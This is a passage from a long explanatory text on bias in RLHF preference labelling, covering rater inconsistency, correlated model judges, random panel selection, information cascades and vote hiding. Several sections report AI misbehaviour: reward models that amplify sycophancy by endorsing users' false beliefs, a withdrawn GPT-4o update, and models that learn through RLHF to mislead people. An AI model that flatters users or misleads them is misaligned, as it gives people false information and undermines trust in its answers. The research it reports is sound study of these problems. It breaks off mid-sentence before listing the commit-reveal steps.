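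### Inconsistent raters who lean the same way

Random slips average out only if they are as likely to go one way as the other. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested this on the inconsistent scores in PRISM and PluriHarms. The same rater's scores for two very similar items differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms.

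In 44 of the PRISM cases, the two items were identical. One rater scored the same reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. The researchers concluded that raters had no real opinion in 25 of the 44 cases and formed one on the spot in another 14. In one of those 14, a rater gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, a reply that could seem balanced one day and evasive another.

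In PluriHarms, raters scored how harmful prompts were. One gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. Raters who contradicted themselves more often tended to be more lenient. The correlation between inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65, and raters with below-median inconsistency gave harm scores about 13.2 points higher than the others. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

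The scale could explain part of this pattern. A rater who gives every dangerous prompt at least 90 cannot produce a 15-point gap, and so looks perfectly consistent, while a rater whose scores are near the middle can contradict themselves in both directions. The flipped verdicts show that a majority label can depend heavily on whose votes the developer keeps, but they do not show which majority was right. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

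Their filter removes people who disagree with themselves, while the check used for HelpSteer2 removes people who disagree with others. Their filter has the advantage of keeping careful dissenters, but it would also keep a rater who follows the same misleading cue every time. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the variation in consistency, so a developer could not easily screen for it when hiring. These results concern scores for harm and for single answers, and they may not fully apply to choices between two answers, which are often easier to make.

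### Choice blindness

Asking raters to explain their choices in writing might help a developer learn which cues they followed. Wu tested how far such explanations can be trusted, using a method that psychologists had developed with photographs of faces. Fifty people recruited through the website Prolific each judged 20 comparisons from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of preference labels. In four of the 20, the page that asked for a justification secretly showed the answer the person had rejected, labeled as their choice.

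Participants failed to point out the swap in 182 of 200 cases (91%), and 39 of the 50 missed all four of their swaps. One participant had been asked why people call Lucifer the morning star and chose the answer that linked the name to the planet Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which said that Lucifer was a planet, and the participant praised it for "specific and accurate information".

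The 91% figure probably overstates how many people forgot their choice. Only 42 of the 200 justifications clearly drew on the substituted answer. Another 69 matched the answer the person had originally chosen, and 71 were too vague to match either. Some participants may have noticed something was wrong but not bothered to report it, and 40% of all participants showed some awareness of the swaps. The page also showed only one answer, whereas many professional labelling tools show both.

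The swap took place after raters had chosen, so it provides little evidence about whether their original preference labels were right. It gives developers reason to be careful with written justifications, since some people will defend a choice they never made. The experiment also didn't push raters towards any particular kind of answer. Unstable preferences become a shared bias only if something raters have in common, such as the instructions or the page layout, shapes them. Wu cites earlier research in which simple changes to wording or display shifted raters' preferences.

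Wu also tried a version of the swap on fifteen model judges by telling each one that it had preferred the answer it rejected. Nine accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4.1% and 33.0% of the time. But when Wu stated each model's choice correctly and then urged it to reconsider, the median model gave in 91.4% of the time. Model judges that catch the swap more often than people do may still abandon their choices when challenged.

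### Working conditions as a possible cause

Raters may also share a bias because of their job. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that long periods of stressful work could make raters favour answers that offer immediate sympathy and unconditional validation. Raters who work for the same contractor, on the same schedule and with the same distressing material might develop this preference together.

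This is still a hypothesis. The cited evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, where workers see violent and abusive material. Some of these workers may also give preference labels, but public sources do not show how often this happens or whether it changes their choices.

A small effect could still matter. If 20% of labels come from raters under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the sympathetic answer, a comparison that would have split evenly splits 53–47 in that answer's favor. A Bradley-Terry reward model would then score the sympathetic answer 0.12 higher, even if the raters' errors are otherwise independent.

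Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose looking for choices that drift during a working session, or that change for many raters at once when a contractor changes its rules. Outsiders would struggle to do this because public datasets don't reliably identify raters and usually don't record what else they had been working on.

### How independent the members of a panel are

Dependence is easier to measure among model judges, because a researcher can give all of them the same thousand items. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) did this with nine models from seven families. The models' main task was to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither, and the reference answer was the majority label from 100 human annotators. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. By the formula for the effective number of raters, nine such judges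 are equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. On a thousand comparisons from RewardBench, a benchmark of preferences with fixed correct choices, they were equivalent to 1.99.

The nine judges' majority was right on 72.0% of the sentence pairs, and the best single judge on 71.8%. In Kohli's simulation of independent judges with the same error rates, the majority was right about 94% of the time. All nine real judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Differences in how hard the items were for everybody explained only 6.8% of the shortfall, or 13.5% when Kohli divided the items more finely.

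Choosing models from different companies helped little. Errors were only slightly more correlated within a family than between families, and each of the three most similar pairs consisted of models from different companies. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Dawid-Skene weighting scored 70.7%, slightly below a simple majority vote. This fits the earlier example of judges who look reliable because they make the same mistakes.

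For human panels on these sentence tasks, Kohli gives an effective number of 4.0 to 5.8. This suggests that people are more independent than models, but the estimate cannot reveal a shared bias. Kohli drew ten labels at random from the pool for each item and treated the annotators as interchangeable, which hides whether two particular people tend to make the same mistakes. The reference answer was also the majority view of those annotators, so an error that most of them made would count as correct.

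Nobody appears to have made a comparable measurement for human preference raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk write that the correlation among RLHF raters "has not been directly measured". They calculate that, at an illustrative correlation of 0.1, a thousand raters in groups of 200 would be worth about 48 independent ones. This assumes that raters are correlated only within each group, for example because each group works for a different contractor.

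### How optimisation amplifies a shared bias

Once a reward model has learned a bias, training can make the favoured behaviour more common than it was before. Shapira and colleagues work out when this happens for sycophancy, which they define as endorsing a false belief that the user has expressed or implied. They compare the trained model with a base model, the language model as it was before RLHF. In their idealised version of training, the new model strikes the best balance between earning reward and staying close to the base model. It gives each answer y a probability proportional to

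(base model's probability of y) × e^(βr(y)),

where r(y) is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the optimisation. Let A(y) be 1 if the answer endorses the false belief and 0 if it corrects it. The proportion of endorsing answers then changes by

Cov(A, e^(βr)) / Z.

The covariance is over the base model's answers to the prompt, and Z is the average of e^(βr) over the same answers. Endorsement therefore becomes more common if it tends to appear in the answers with the largest weights e^(βr), and less common if correction tends to appear in those answers.

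Under weak optimisation, the proportion of endorsing answers changes by roughly β × p(1 − p) × d, where p is the proportion in the base model and d is the average reward of endorsing answers minus the average reward of correcting ones. Suppose p is 30% and every endorsing answer scores 0.20 higher than every correcting one, which is the gap a reward model would learn if raters chose the endorsing answer 55% of the time. With β = 1, the approximation gives an increase of 4.2 percentage points and the exact formula gives 4.4. With β = 4, the proportion rises from 30% to 49%.

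Majority labels would make this worse. As in the earlier example of the longer answer, a 55% lean among individual raters becomes a score difference of 0.82 when a reward model learns from the majority votes of 25-person panels. If the developer keeps β at 4 instead of reducing it to allow for the larger rewards, 92% of the trained model's answers would endorse the false belief.

The formula also implies that weak optimisation barely amplifies a bias when the base model almost always corrects the user, because p(1 − p) is then close to zero.

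Stronger optimisation can reverse the direction of the change, because it gives extra weight to rare answers with very high rewards. Suppose all correcting answers score 0.5, while 95% of endorsing answers score 0 and the remaining 5% score 3. Endorsing answers then score 0.15 on average, so a developer who compared only the average rewards would expect their proportion to fall. From a starting proportion of 30%, it falls to 28% at β = 0.5 but rises to 34% at β = 1.

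To connect the reward to the raters, Shapira and colleagues consider only comparisons between an endorsing answer and a correcting one. For each pair, they take the log-odds that raters prefer the endorsing answer, then average over the pairs that the base model would produce. When the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters' choices exactly, endorsing answers get the higher average reward if and only if this average is positive. Strong disapproval in a few pairs can therefore outweigh a mild preference in many. For example, if raters prefer the endorsing answer by 55 to 45 in nine pairs out of ten and the correcting answer by 95 to 5 in the tenth, the average is (9 × 0.20 − 2.94)/10, or about −0.11.

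The researchers tested the link between reward and behaviour on factual questions that included a user's mistaken belief, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question, they generated 64 answers endorsing the belief and 64 correcting it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The endorsing answers had the higher average reward on about 30 to 40% of the questions. The researchers then had a language model produce several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made sycophancy more common on the questions where endorsing answers had the higher average reward, and less common on the rest.

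This supports the second half of their argument, the step from reward to behaviour. It does not test the first half, because the researchers did not measure the biases of the people or models whose labels trained those reward models. Moreover, the average reward favoured the truthful answer on most of the questions.

The best-known case in a widely used product is a GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 because the model had become too agreeable. Shapira and colleagues cite an account by the company as one of several that blame such changes on giving too much weight to short-term preference signals, which is consistent with amplification. But they also point out that most evidence of sycophancy increasing after RLHF is observational and often does not separate the effect of the learned reward from that of the training method. The case is not evidence that a panel of paid raters shared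 the bias.

Their analysis holds the reward fixed, but training can also change which mistakes raters make. Wu cites work by Wen and colleagues from before 2025, which found that language models can learn through RLHF to mislead people. A bias that affected few comparisons when the developer collected the labels might affect many more once the model has learned to exploit it.

### What accuracy figures conceal

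Developers commonly check a reward model by counting how often it ranks the preferred answer higher on comparisons kept out of training. To test how well this check detects bad labels, Wu swapped the chosen and rejected answers in a random share of the 160,800 training comparisons in HH-RLHF. Wu then trained reward models on the altered data and tested them on 8,552 comparisons with unchanged labels.

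The middle column of the table shows how much accuracy the smaller of two models lost. The last column shows the calculated score difference that an ideal Bradley-Terry model would learn for a single comparison on which 80% of raters originally preferred one answer.

| Labels swapped | Accuracy lost (percentage points) | Score difference for an 80–20 comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1.39 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 1.05 |
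| 20% | 2.5 | 0.75 |
| 30% | 4.5 | 0.49 |
| 50% | 17.4 | 0 |

Random swaps, like the raters' slips in the earlier example, shrink the score difference but leave the same answer ahead until half of the labels are wrong. Accuracy depends only on which answer is ahead. In Wu's experiment, the average difference between chosen and rejected answers halved when 16.3% of labels were wrong for a model with 86 million parameters, and when 32.6% were wrong for one with 2 billion. The calculated difference in the table halves at about 22%.

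A developer can compensate for a smaller score difference with stronger optimisation, so a smaller difference is not always harmful. Wu therefore used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, then scored the winners with a reward model trained on the original labels. Picking helped less as the share of swapped labels rose, and at 50% it did not help at all. The corrupted reward models' own scores kept rising with the number of answers, so a developer who relied on them would have seen steady apparent improvement.

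These errors were random, whereas a shared bias pushes labels in one direction. In another version, Wu swapped 30% of the labels, choosing the comparisons with either the smallest or the largest score differences. Swapping the close comparisons nearly destroyed the signal, while swapping the clear ones left it largely intact. This matters because a cue such as length probably decides close comparisons most easily. But Wu never swapped labels towards a cue, so the experiment does not measure the effect of a shared preference for long answers.

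It does show that random errors can make a reward model rely more on length. The correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 when 30% were swapped. With 50% swapped, the labels contained no information about which answer people preferred, but the model still tended to rank longer answers higher.

Serious mistakes can remain in a popular dataset for months. Wu describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a set of preference labels from model judges. Researchers found the bug only by inspecting the data by hand. After they corrected the scores, a different answer had the highest score in nearly half of the examples.

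A shared bias would be even harder to detect from accuracy than Wu's random errors. Wu tested every reward model on unchanged labels, but a developer's test labels normally come from the same raters as the training labels and contain the same bias. Suppose raters always choose the longer answer, which is better 60% of the time. A reward model that measured only length would agree with every test label but be wrong on 40% of the comparisons.

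## Choosing raters at random

If raters can choose which comparisons to judge, people with strong views on a topic will tend to choose comparisons about it, and anyone who wants a particular answer to win can look for the comparisons that matter to them. A random draw removes that choice and protects a panel against a hostile minority, but a bias that most of the pool shares will also be common on the panel.

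### How a draw works

The developer fixes the comparison, including the prompt, both answers and the instructions, before k raters are drawn at random from the pool. If the raters were drawn first, someone who knew who they were could write comparisons to suit them. The chosen raters may not swap the comparison with a colleague or decline it without good reason.

Random selection can fail to produce a representative panel when raters can refuse cases. Suppose 20% of the pool is hostile, meaning they will all vote for the same wrong answer. Hostile raters accept every case, everyone else refuses half of theirs, and the developer fills empty seats by drawing again from the same pool. A third of the raters who serve are then hostile, and their chance of holding a majority on a three-person panel rises from 10% to 26%.

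The Chinese shopping site Taobao ran a public jury for disputes between its buyers and sellers, and it assigned cases at random to make it hard for jurors to coordinate on one case. According to Kwan, Yang and Zhang's *Crowd-judging on Two-sided Platforms*, the site shuffled cases into batches, sent each batch to a random subset of jurors, and shuffled the order again for each juror. Jurors could skip a case, but Taobao watched for people who skipped many in a row and suspended those who persisted.

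If raters don't trust whoever runs the draw, someone may try to manipulate the random number itself. As of 2021, the blockchain court Kleros took its numbers from the cryptographic fingerprints of new Ethereum blocks. Nobody can predict these, but Lesaege and colleagues point out that a miner who disliked the resulting panel could withhold the block and forfeit its reward. They also reject a simpler method in which two parties generate the number together, because an attacker could act as both parties, fill the panel with their own accounts and one victim, then outvote the victim and take their deposit. A developer labelling its own data can use an ordinary random number generator, since it has little reason to rig the draw against itself. If it claims that its raters speak for the public, however, outsiders may want a draw they can check.

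When the draw works, raters cannot choose which cases they judge, and an attacker with accounts in the pool cannot be sure of getting onto any particular panel. The panel is also an unbiased sample of the pool. Its share of votes for an answer can differ from the pool's share on any one draw, by an amount that depends on the panel size k, but over many draws it averages out to the pool's share.

### Uniform, stratified and stake-weighted draws

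A uniform draw of k raters from a pool of n people gives each person the same k/n chance of selection. Much of the theory comes from citizens' assemblies, panels of ordinary people who deliberate on public policy, where researchers call random selection "sortition". *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) treats the uniform draw as the ideal, but reports that many organisers add quotas for features such as gender, age or residence to avoid grossly unrepresentative panels.

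A stratified draw takes a set number of people from each group, which can make the panel more representative and its result more precise. Suppose half the pool are programmers, and 90% of programmers but only 10% of the others prefer answer A, so the pool as a whole is evenly split. A uniform draw of ten people has a typical error of 15.8 percentage points. If the developer draws five from each half, the error falls to 9.5 points, because the panel can no longer contain eight programmers by chance. Stratifying would not reduce the error if both groups preferred A at the same rate.

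Quotas also give people unequal chances of selection. If a pool contains 80 graduates and 20 non-graduates, and a panel of ten must have five of each, a graduate has a 6.25% chance of a seat and a non-graduate has 25%. A graduate could nearly quadruple their chance by hiding their degree. Gambhir, Flanigan and Roth (2025), in *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition*, note that some inequality is unavoidable when organisers must correct a skewed pool. They add that very high or very low chances are unfair and give people a reason to manipulate the process.

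With several quotas at once, many different panels may satisfy them all, and the organisers need a rule for choosing one. A method called LEXIMIN aims to be fair to individuals by making the lowest individual chance of selection as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) instead maximises the entropy of the draw, a measure of its randomness, which makes every panel that meets the quotas equally likely. Some older procedures control neither each person's chance of selection nor each panel's, and can leave people with an unusual combination of features almost no chance of a seat.

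Kleros weights its random draw by deposit, so jurors who deposit more tokens are more likely to get a seat and can hold several. The panel's vote therefore estimates how all the jurors would vote if their votes were weighted by deposit, which may be very different from the result if each person had one vote. Lesaege and colleagues propose that some future courts could limit each person to one vote by admitting only people on a register of verified humans. A contractor that has checked its raters' identities already has such a register, and there is no obvious reason why raters with more money to deposit would judge answers better.

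### The chance of capturing a panel

Suppose a fraction q of a large pool will vote for the wrong answer and everyone else will vote for the right one. A random panel with an odd number of seats, k, then chooses the wrong answer with probability

P(k, q) = Σ C(k, j) q^j (1 − q)^(k−j), summed over every j greater than k/2.

This is Condorcet's formula with the share of wrong votes in place of the raters' accuracy. If 20% of raters are hostile, they win a three-person panel when they hold two or three of the seats, which has a probability of 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104.

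| Share of the pool voting for the wrong answer | 3 seats | 15 seats | 101 seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (a hostile minority) | 0.104 | 0.004 | under 0.001 |
| 60% (a shared bias) | 0.648 | 0.787 | 0.979 |

With a larger random panel, a minority of the pool is less likely to decide the label, but a biased majority is more likely to. The same is true when a system sends appeals to larger panels drawn from the same pool.

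Small panels remain vulnerable to an attacker who does not care which comparisons they win. If 20% of raters were hostile, they would hold a majority on about 4,160 of 40,000 three-person panels. With 15 raters on each comparison, that number falls to about 170, but the developer has to pay for five times as many labels.

The first row of the table also assumes that everyone outside the hostile group votes correctly. On a close comparison, the other 80% might split evenly. Each vote then goes to the attacker's answer with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. The attacker's answer wins as often as in the second row, where a bias affects three fifths of the pool, and adding seats makes it win more often.

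The formula treats the seats as independent, which is nearly true for a large pool. In a pool of only 20 raters, four of them hostile, the chance that hostile raters hold a majority on a three-person panel is slightly lower, at 0.088, because each hostile rater who takes a seat leaves fewer hostile raters for the remaining seats.

### How the pool becomes narrower before the draw

A random draw can represent only the people on the list. Organisers of a citizens' assembly usually invite a large random sample of the population, then draw the panel from those who volunteer. Suppose a population contains equal numbers of two groups, and 10% of one group accept the invitation but only 2% of the other. The first group will make up 83% of the pool, and a uniform draw will reproduce that imbalance. Quotas can restore equal numbers, but the panel will still be unrepresentative if the volunteers from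 the second group think differently from those who did not volunteer. People who sign up for paid labelling work may differ from a model's users in similar ways.

Screening narrows the pool further. For InstructGPT in 2022, OpenAI's researchers compared applicants' choices with their own, scored the answers applicants wrote to sensitive prompts, and tested how well applicants could flag sensitive speech. Choosing people who think like the researchers is sensible if raters are meant to stand in for them, but it can make the researchers' own biases more common among raters. Suppose 60% of applicants favour long answers, as the researchers do, and screening turns away half of the other 40%. The bias then affects 75% of the pool, and the chance that most members of a 15-person panel have it rises from 0.787 to 0.983, even if the panel is drawn from the pool at random.

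According to Coyne, the researchers on Anthropic's early RLHF project chose raters mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, rather than filtering them by agreement. They hoped that diversity and the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for less intensive checking. Coyne argues that selecting raters for agreement with the designers is flatly inconsistent with claiming that the raters have authority as representatives of the public. If the raters' role is instead to supply evidence about harm, he recommends a diverse pool over a proportional one, since a small group may notice harms that others overlook. A stratified draw can produce such a pool by giving small groups more seats than a proportional draw would.

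Screening out inconsistent raters is harder, since their backgrounds and traits give little warning, as *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* reports.

People also leave after the draw. Gambhir and colleagues explain that assembly members often do so on or around the first day, leaving the panel too small or its groups unbalanced. Organisers therefore choose substitutes or a larger panel before they know who will leave. A controversial topic or bad weather can keep several people away at once, but an earlier method assumed that people drop out independently and that organisers know each person's chance of leaving. Gambhir and colleagues developed an algorithm that prepares for the worst pattern of departures within a chosen margin of error around the estimated dropout rates. On data from real assemblies, preparing for too much uncertainty tended to give worse results than preparing for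 too little.

In preference labelling, dropout could create a shared bias if raters with certain tastes are more likely to quit. For example, raters who dislike long answers may be the first to quit a job that requires reading them. Replacing them with random draws from the remaining pool would restore the number of raters, but the opinions of those who quit would still be underrepresented.

A better pool of raters would not remove a bias that comes from the job itself, because the same conditions affect whoever is selected. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect that stressful work causes one such bias.

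### How the pool's composition affects labels and models

Raters' backgrounds can affect what they report. Pandita and Homan (2026), in *Toward a Human-Centered and Perspective-Aware Framework for Reproducible ML Evaluation*, cite studies that link disagreement to race, gender, age, education, first language and beliefs. Their own work examined how US political groups rated the offensiveness of online comments. Independents agreed most, with one another and with other groups. Republicans agreed least among themselves, and Democrats agreed least with other groups. These results suggest that changing the mix of raters in a pool can change both the majority's verdict and how divided the panel looks, although the ratings were not preference labels.

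To estimate a group's opinion well, a panel also needs more raters from that group when its members disagree more. Pandita and Homan criticise the convention of collecting three to five labels per item in model evaluation. In their simulations, collecting more than ten labels per item often made the comparison of two models more reliable, even when this meant using fewer items. A panel of three cannot represent seven demographic features on each comparison, so a developer using panels that small can only make the dataset as a whole representative.

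In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) tested this approach on preference labels. They started with the people who had scored answers for the PRISM dataset and set quotas to match US adults on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. The largest panel that could meet all the quotas, within a 10% tolerance, had 145 members. They drew one such panel with LEXIMIN and trained language models only on its preferences.

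They also tried a version that kept everyone's labels but weighted each rater by their chance of selection. Let L_i be rater i's average training loss, a measure of how badly the model fits that rater's choices, and let π_i be the rater's chance of a seat. If the developer averages the panel's loss over all possible draws, the result is

(1/k) Σ π_i L_i, summed over everyone in the pool.

The weighted version minimises this average directly, so its result doesn't depend on a single random draw. Both versions average over each rater's comparisons, so a rater who judged a hundred pairs has no more influence than one with the same weight who judged ten.

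The researchers compared the trained models against a list of 75 principles from a separate, representative panel of Americans. The model trained on the 145-person panel ranked first under all six methods they used to combine the results. The weighted version also did better than the model trained on the full pool without weights, and the effects grew with model size.

This is good evidence that choosing different raters can change a model's behaviour, but weaker evidence that drawing a panel is better than using weights. The weighted version has the same objective as the average panel, so the panel's advantage could have come from a lucky draw or from training on a smaller dataset. The panel also included people from several countries, although the quotas were based on the United States. The principles measure how well a model fits what Americans say they want, so if most Americans share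 a bias, a more representative panel could make the model follow it more closely.

### The Taobao public jury

Evidence on how panel members' own interests affect their votes comes from Taobao's jury, which decided disputes between buyers and sellers rather than preference labels. Kwan and colleagues analysed about 618,000 disputes, with 6.2 million votes, from June 2016 to February 2018. In a typical case, a buyer wanted a refund because the goods did not match the description. Jurors were volunteers who had been Taobao members for at least a year, had good credit records, and had passed an exam. They voted independently, and the first side to reach seven votes (sixteen for part of the period) won.

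Buyers and sellers sat on the same cases, and seller jurors were 4.07 percentage points more likely than buyer jurors to support the seller. Just under 40% of all votes went to sellers, so this is a relative difference of about 10%. The gap was about a third larger in cases where the first three votes were not unanimous. It also widened when jurors learned that majorities had ruled against their own side more often than they themselves had, which suggests that showing people the results can make a bias worse.

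The gap shows that buyers and sellers judged differently, but without an independent record of who deserved to win, it does not show which group was closer to the truth. It also would not reveal a bias that both groups shared.

Among jurors with no experience, the gap was about 23 points. The juror who cast the median vote had already judged more than 10,000 cases, and at that level of experience the gap was 1.3 points, or 95% smaller. But the median juror judged only three cases during the study, and the study's formula still gives a gap of about 14 points at that juror's experience level. The gap also narrowed as individual jurors gained experience, so the pattern was probably not just due to biased jurors quitting sooner.

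Although Taobao distributed cases at random, its panels consisted of whoever answered first. Experienced jurors responded faster, and the most active tenth cast more than 90% of the votes. Drawing jurors uniformly from the full pool would have put many more beginners on each panel and probably increased the bias.

Kwan and colleagues simulated how juror bias would affect verdicts under the seven-vote rule. Bias among sellers alone changed about 0.3% of outcomes, while bias among buyers alone changed about 2.2%, because buyers cast roughly 85% of the votes. Most cases were clear enough that a few biased votes did not change the verdict. Requiring sixteen votes instead of seven reduced the number of changed outcomes by only 5 to 17%, because less experienced jurors cast the extra votes. Doubling recruitment increased the number of changed outcomes by 15 to 17%. Sending cases with a 3–2 split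 among the first five votes to experienced jurors only was more effective, reducing the number by 41 to 71%.

Choosing equal numbers of buyers and sellers would have cancelled out their biases only if those biases were equally strong, though it might have looked fairer. Sellers complained about bias even though its effect on verdicts was small. In early 2018, the Taobao unit responsible for these disputes sent fewer of them to the jury, partly because of these complaints, and then stopped sending them altogether.

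A labelling platform that offers comparisons to everyone and closes them after enough votes would also fill its panels with the fastest raters. On Taobao these were the most experienced volunteers, but among people paid per label, the fastest may be the least careful. A developer collecting evidence could check this by testing raters on comparisons with known answers, then select those who do well more often. If the raters are supposed to represent the public, favouring experienced people would weaken that claim, which depends partly on everyone having an equal chance of selection.

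## Hiding votes: blind labelling and commit-reveal

Members of a randomly selected panel can still influence one another if they see earlier votes before casting their own. Suppose raters take turns judging which of two answers, A or B, gives sounder advice, and each can see the earlier votes. Judging alone, each rater would pick the better answer 70% of the time. Their errors are independent, and A and B are equally likely to be better before anyone reads them. The first two raters vote for B. The third reads both answers and thinks A is better.

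A third rater who prefers A but only wants to be right should still vote for B. The first vote shows what the first rater thought. The second is weaker evidence, because a second rater who preferred A would have had one judgement on each side and might have chosen B by tossing a coin. The probability of two votes for B is therefore 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.595 if B is better, and 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.195 if A is better. The votes favour B by about three to one, and the third rater's own judgement favours A by only seven to three, so there is a 57% chance that B is better.

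The fourth rater can work out that the third would have voted for B regardless, so the third vote tells them nothing new. They face the same choice as the third rater and also vote for B, and so does everyone after them. Economists call this an information cascade. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, worked out how often it ends on the right answer. If each person's own judgement is right with probability p, then in a long sequence that probability is

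p(1 + p) / (2(1 − p + p²)).

At p = 0.7, this is 75.3%, no matter how many people vote. The table compares it with a majority vote among raters who cannot see one another's votes.

| Raters | Majority right, votes hidden | Majority right, votes visible in turn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 74.2% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 75.1% |
| 25 | 98.3% | 75.3% |

Visible votes lower accuracy by about four percentage points on a panel of three, the usual minimum in the better-documented preference datasets. The loss grows with panel size because extra raters add no information once a cascade has begun.

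They also make the result look far more certain than it is. Whenever the first two raters agree, which happens 79% of the time, a panel of 25 is unanimous, and about a quarter of these unanimous verdicts are wrong. A developer also couldn't learn from the votes how opinion divides, since a population split 70 to 30 would usually appear as 25 to 0.

People in laboratory experiments do not always follow this logic, and some trust their own evidence over a run of matching choices. But the pattern does occur outside the laboratory. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of patients who refuse a good donor kidney because earlier patients in the queue refused it. Raters paid per comparison also have a simpler reason to copy, since copying saves reading.

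The problem arises because people see earlier votes without the evidence behind them. If each person could also see what earlier people knew, the shared evidence would keep growing and the group would eventually settle on the right choice. A labelling tool that showed earlier raters' reasons would come closer to this. But all the raters read the same two answers, so a reason helps only if it points out something others missed, such as a wrong dose in a medical answer.

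### Experiments on seeing other people's answers

The best-known experiment on this subject used numerical estimates, not preference labels. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, recruited 144 students in Zurich and put them in groups of twelve. Each student answered six factual questions, such as how many murders the Swiss authorities registered in 2006, and gave five estimates for each. Between estimates, the students saw the group's average, everyone's answers or nothing, depending on the question. The researchers paid them for accurate estimates and gave no reward for agreeing.

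When students saw other people's answers, their estimates moved closer together and they became more confident, but the group's central estimate did not become significantly more accurate. The true value also ended up nearer the edge of the group's range, so an observer had to include about one more estimate on each side to be sure of capturing it.

The group's error stayed about the same or fell slightly, although some later papers say the group got worse. The harm was that the answers became less spread out, and a wider spread would have warned an observer that the group was unsure.

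Individual answers can become more accurate without making the group's average more accurate. Suppose the truth is 7 and three people guess 2, 6 and 10. Their average is 6. If each person then moves halfway towards that average, the guesses become 4, 6 and 8. The individuals' mean squared error falls from 11.7 to 3.7, but the average is still 6. This may explain part of the improvement reported in *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour*, where people in groups of six estimated proportions. On a scale of 0 to 100, the median participant's error fell from 11.9 to 10.0 after they saw the others' answers, and to 9.8 after another round.

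Social influence sometimes improves the group's answer too. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy (2015)* cites earlier work in which people gave more accurate estimates after receiving statistics or arguments from the previous round. In *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds*, Mavrodiev, Tessone and Schweitzer (2012) built a model that reproduces the Zurich results and suggests that whether influence helps depends on where the group starts. On questions like these, a few people guess far too high, which pulls the average well above the typical guess. When others move towards the average, the typical guess rises, which helps if it began too low and hurts if it began too high.

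In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and found a related pattern. Groups were more likely to improve after exchanging estimates if their first guesses included a long tail of extreme values. This benefit probably doesn't carry over to preference labels, because a rater who chooses between two answers cannot make an extreme guess for the others to correct.

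Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues (2019), in *Studying the "Wisdom of Crowds" at Scale*, provide evidence closer to labelling, because many of their questions had a fixed set of options. In their study, 1,707 online workers gave about 510,000 answers to 1,000 questions on 50 topics, from dog breeds to film prizes. Workers saw either no earlier answers, the three most recent, three from the most confident people, or the leading answers so far. The first three people to answer each question never saw anyone else's answer.

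On questions with fixed options, the most popular answer was right 72% of the time when workers saw no other answers and 67% when they saw the leading answers. Showing recent or confident answers made no significant difference. Showing the leading answers did the most harm when the first three people happened to do poorly. Those crowds never recovered, but crowds in the other two groups did. This is probably because recent answers are soon replaced by newer ones, while a running tally still counts the early mistakes.

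The results for numerical questions were less clear. The crowd's average relative error was 0.22 when workers saw no one else's answers and between 0.16 and 0.19 when they did. But when the researchers ranked the crowd's answer against those of individual workers, the crowd did worse if workers had been shown the consensus. The two measures may disagree because a few very large errors can dominate an average but hardly affect a rank.

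All these questions had answers that the researchers could check. Lorenz and colleagues expect herding to be stronger on matters of opinion, which have no correct answer to counter it. Many preference comparisons are matters of opinion. Discussion does not reliably help either. Simoiu and colleagues cite work by the psychologist Asher Koriat in which group discussion improved accuracy on questions that people usually got right and reduced it on questions that they usually got wrong, which are the kind a shared bias creates.

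### Blinding by a trusted platform

The simplest way to hide votes is for the labelling platform to show no rater another's vote until all the votes are in. The platform should also hide running totals, the number of raters who have disagreed, and any other sign that a comparison is controversial. Researchers call this blind or independent labelling. NVIDIA's raters for HelpSteer3-Preference worked this way.

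Blinding requires trust in the operator, who can read every vote early, leak it or change it. This hardly matters for a company that labels its own data, since it could alter the dataset afterwards anyway. Raters can be a bigger source of leaks. If they discuss difficult comparisons in a shared chat channel, they can learn how others voted even though the platform hides the votes.

Blockchain courts cannot rely on an operator to hide votes, because the program that counts them runs in public and anyone can read what it receives. The same problem could arise if rival companies pooled preference labels and none trusted another to hold the votes. Commit-reveal solves it by letting voters post something that fixes their vote without showing it.

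### How commit-reveal works

The method relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a string of fixed length. The same text always gives the same string, but nobody can feasibly work back from the string to the text or find two texts that give the same string. George, in *Learning and Improvement in Kleros Mechanism Design*, describes the procedure for a juror called Alice. Applied to a choice between two answers, it has five steps:

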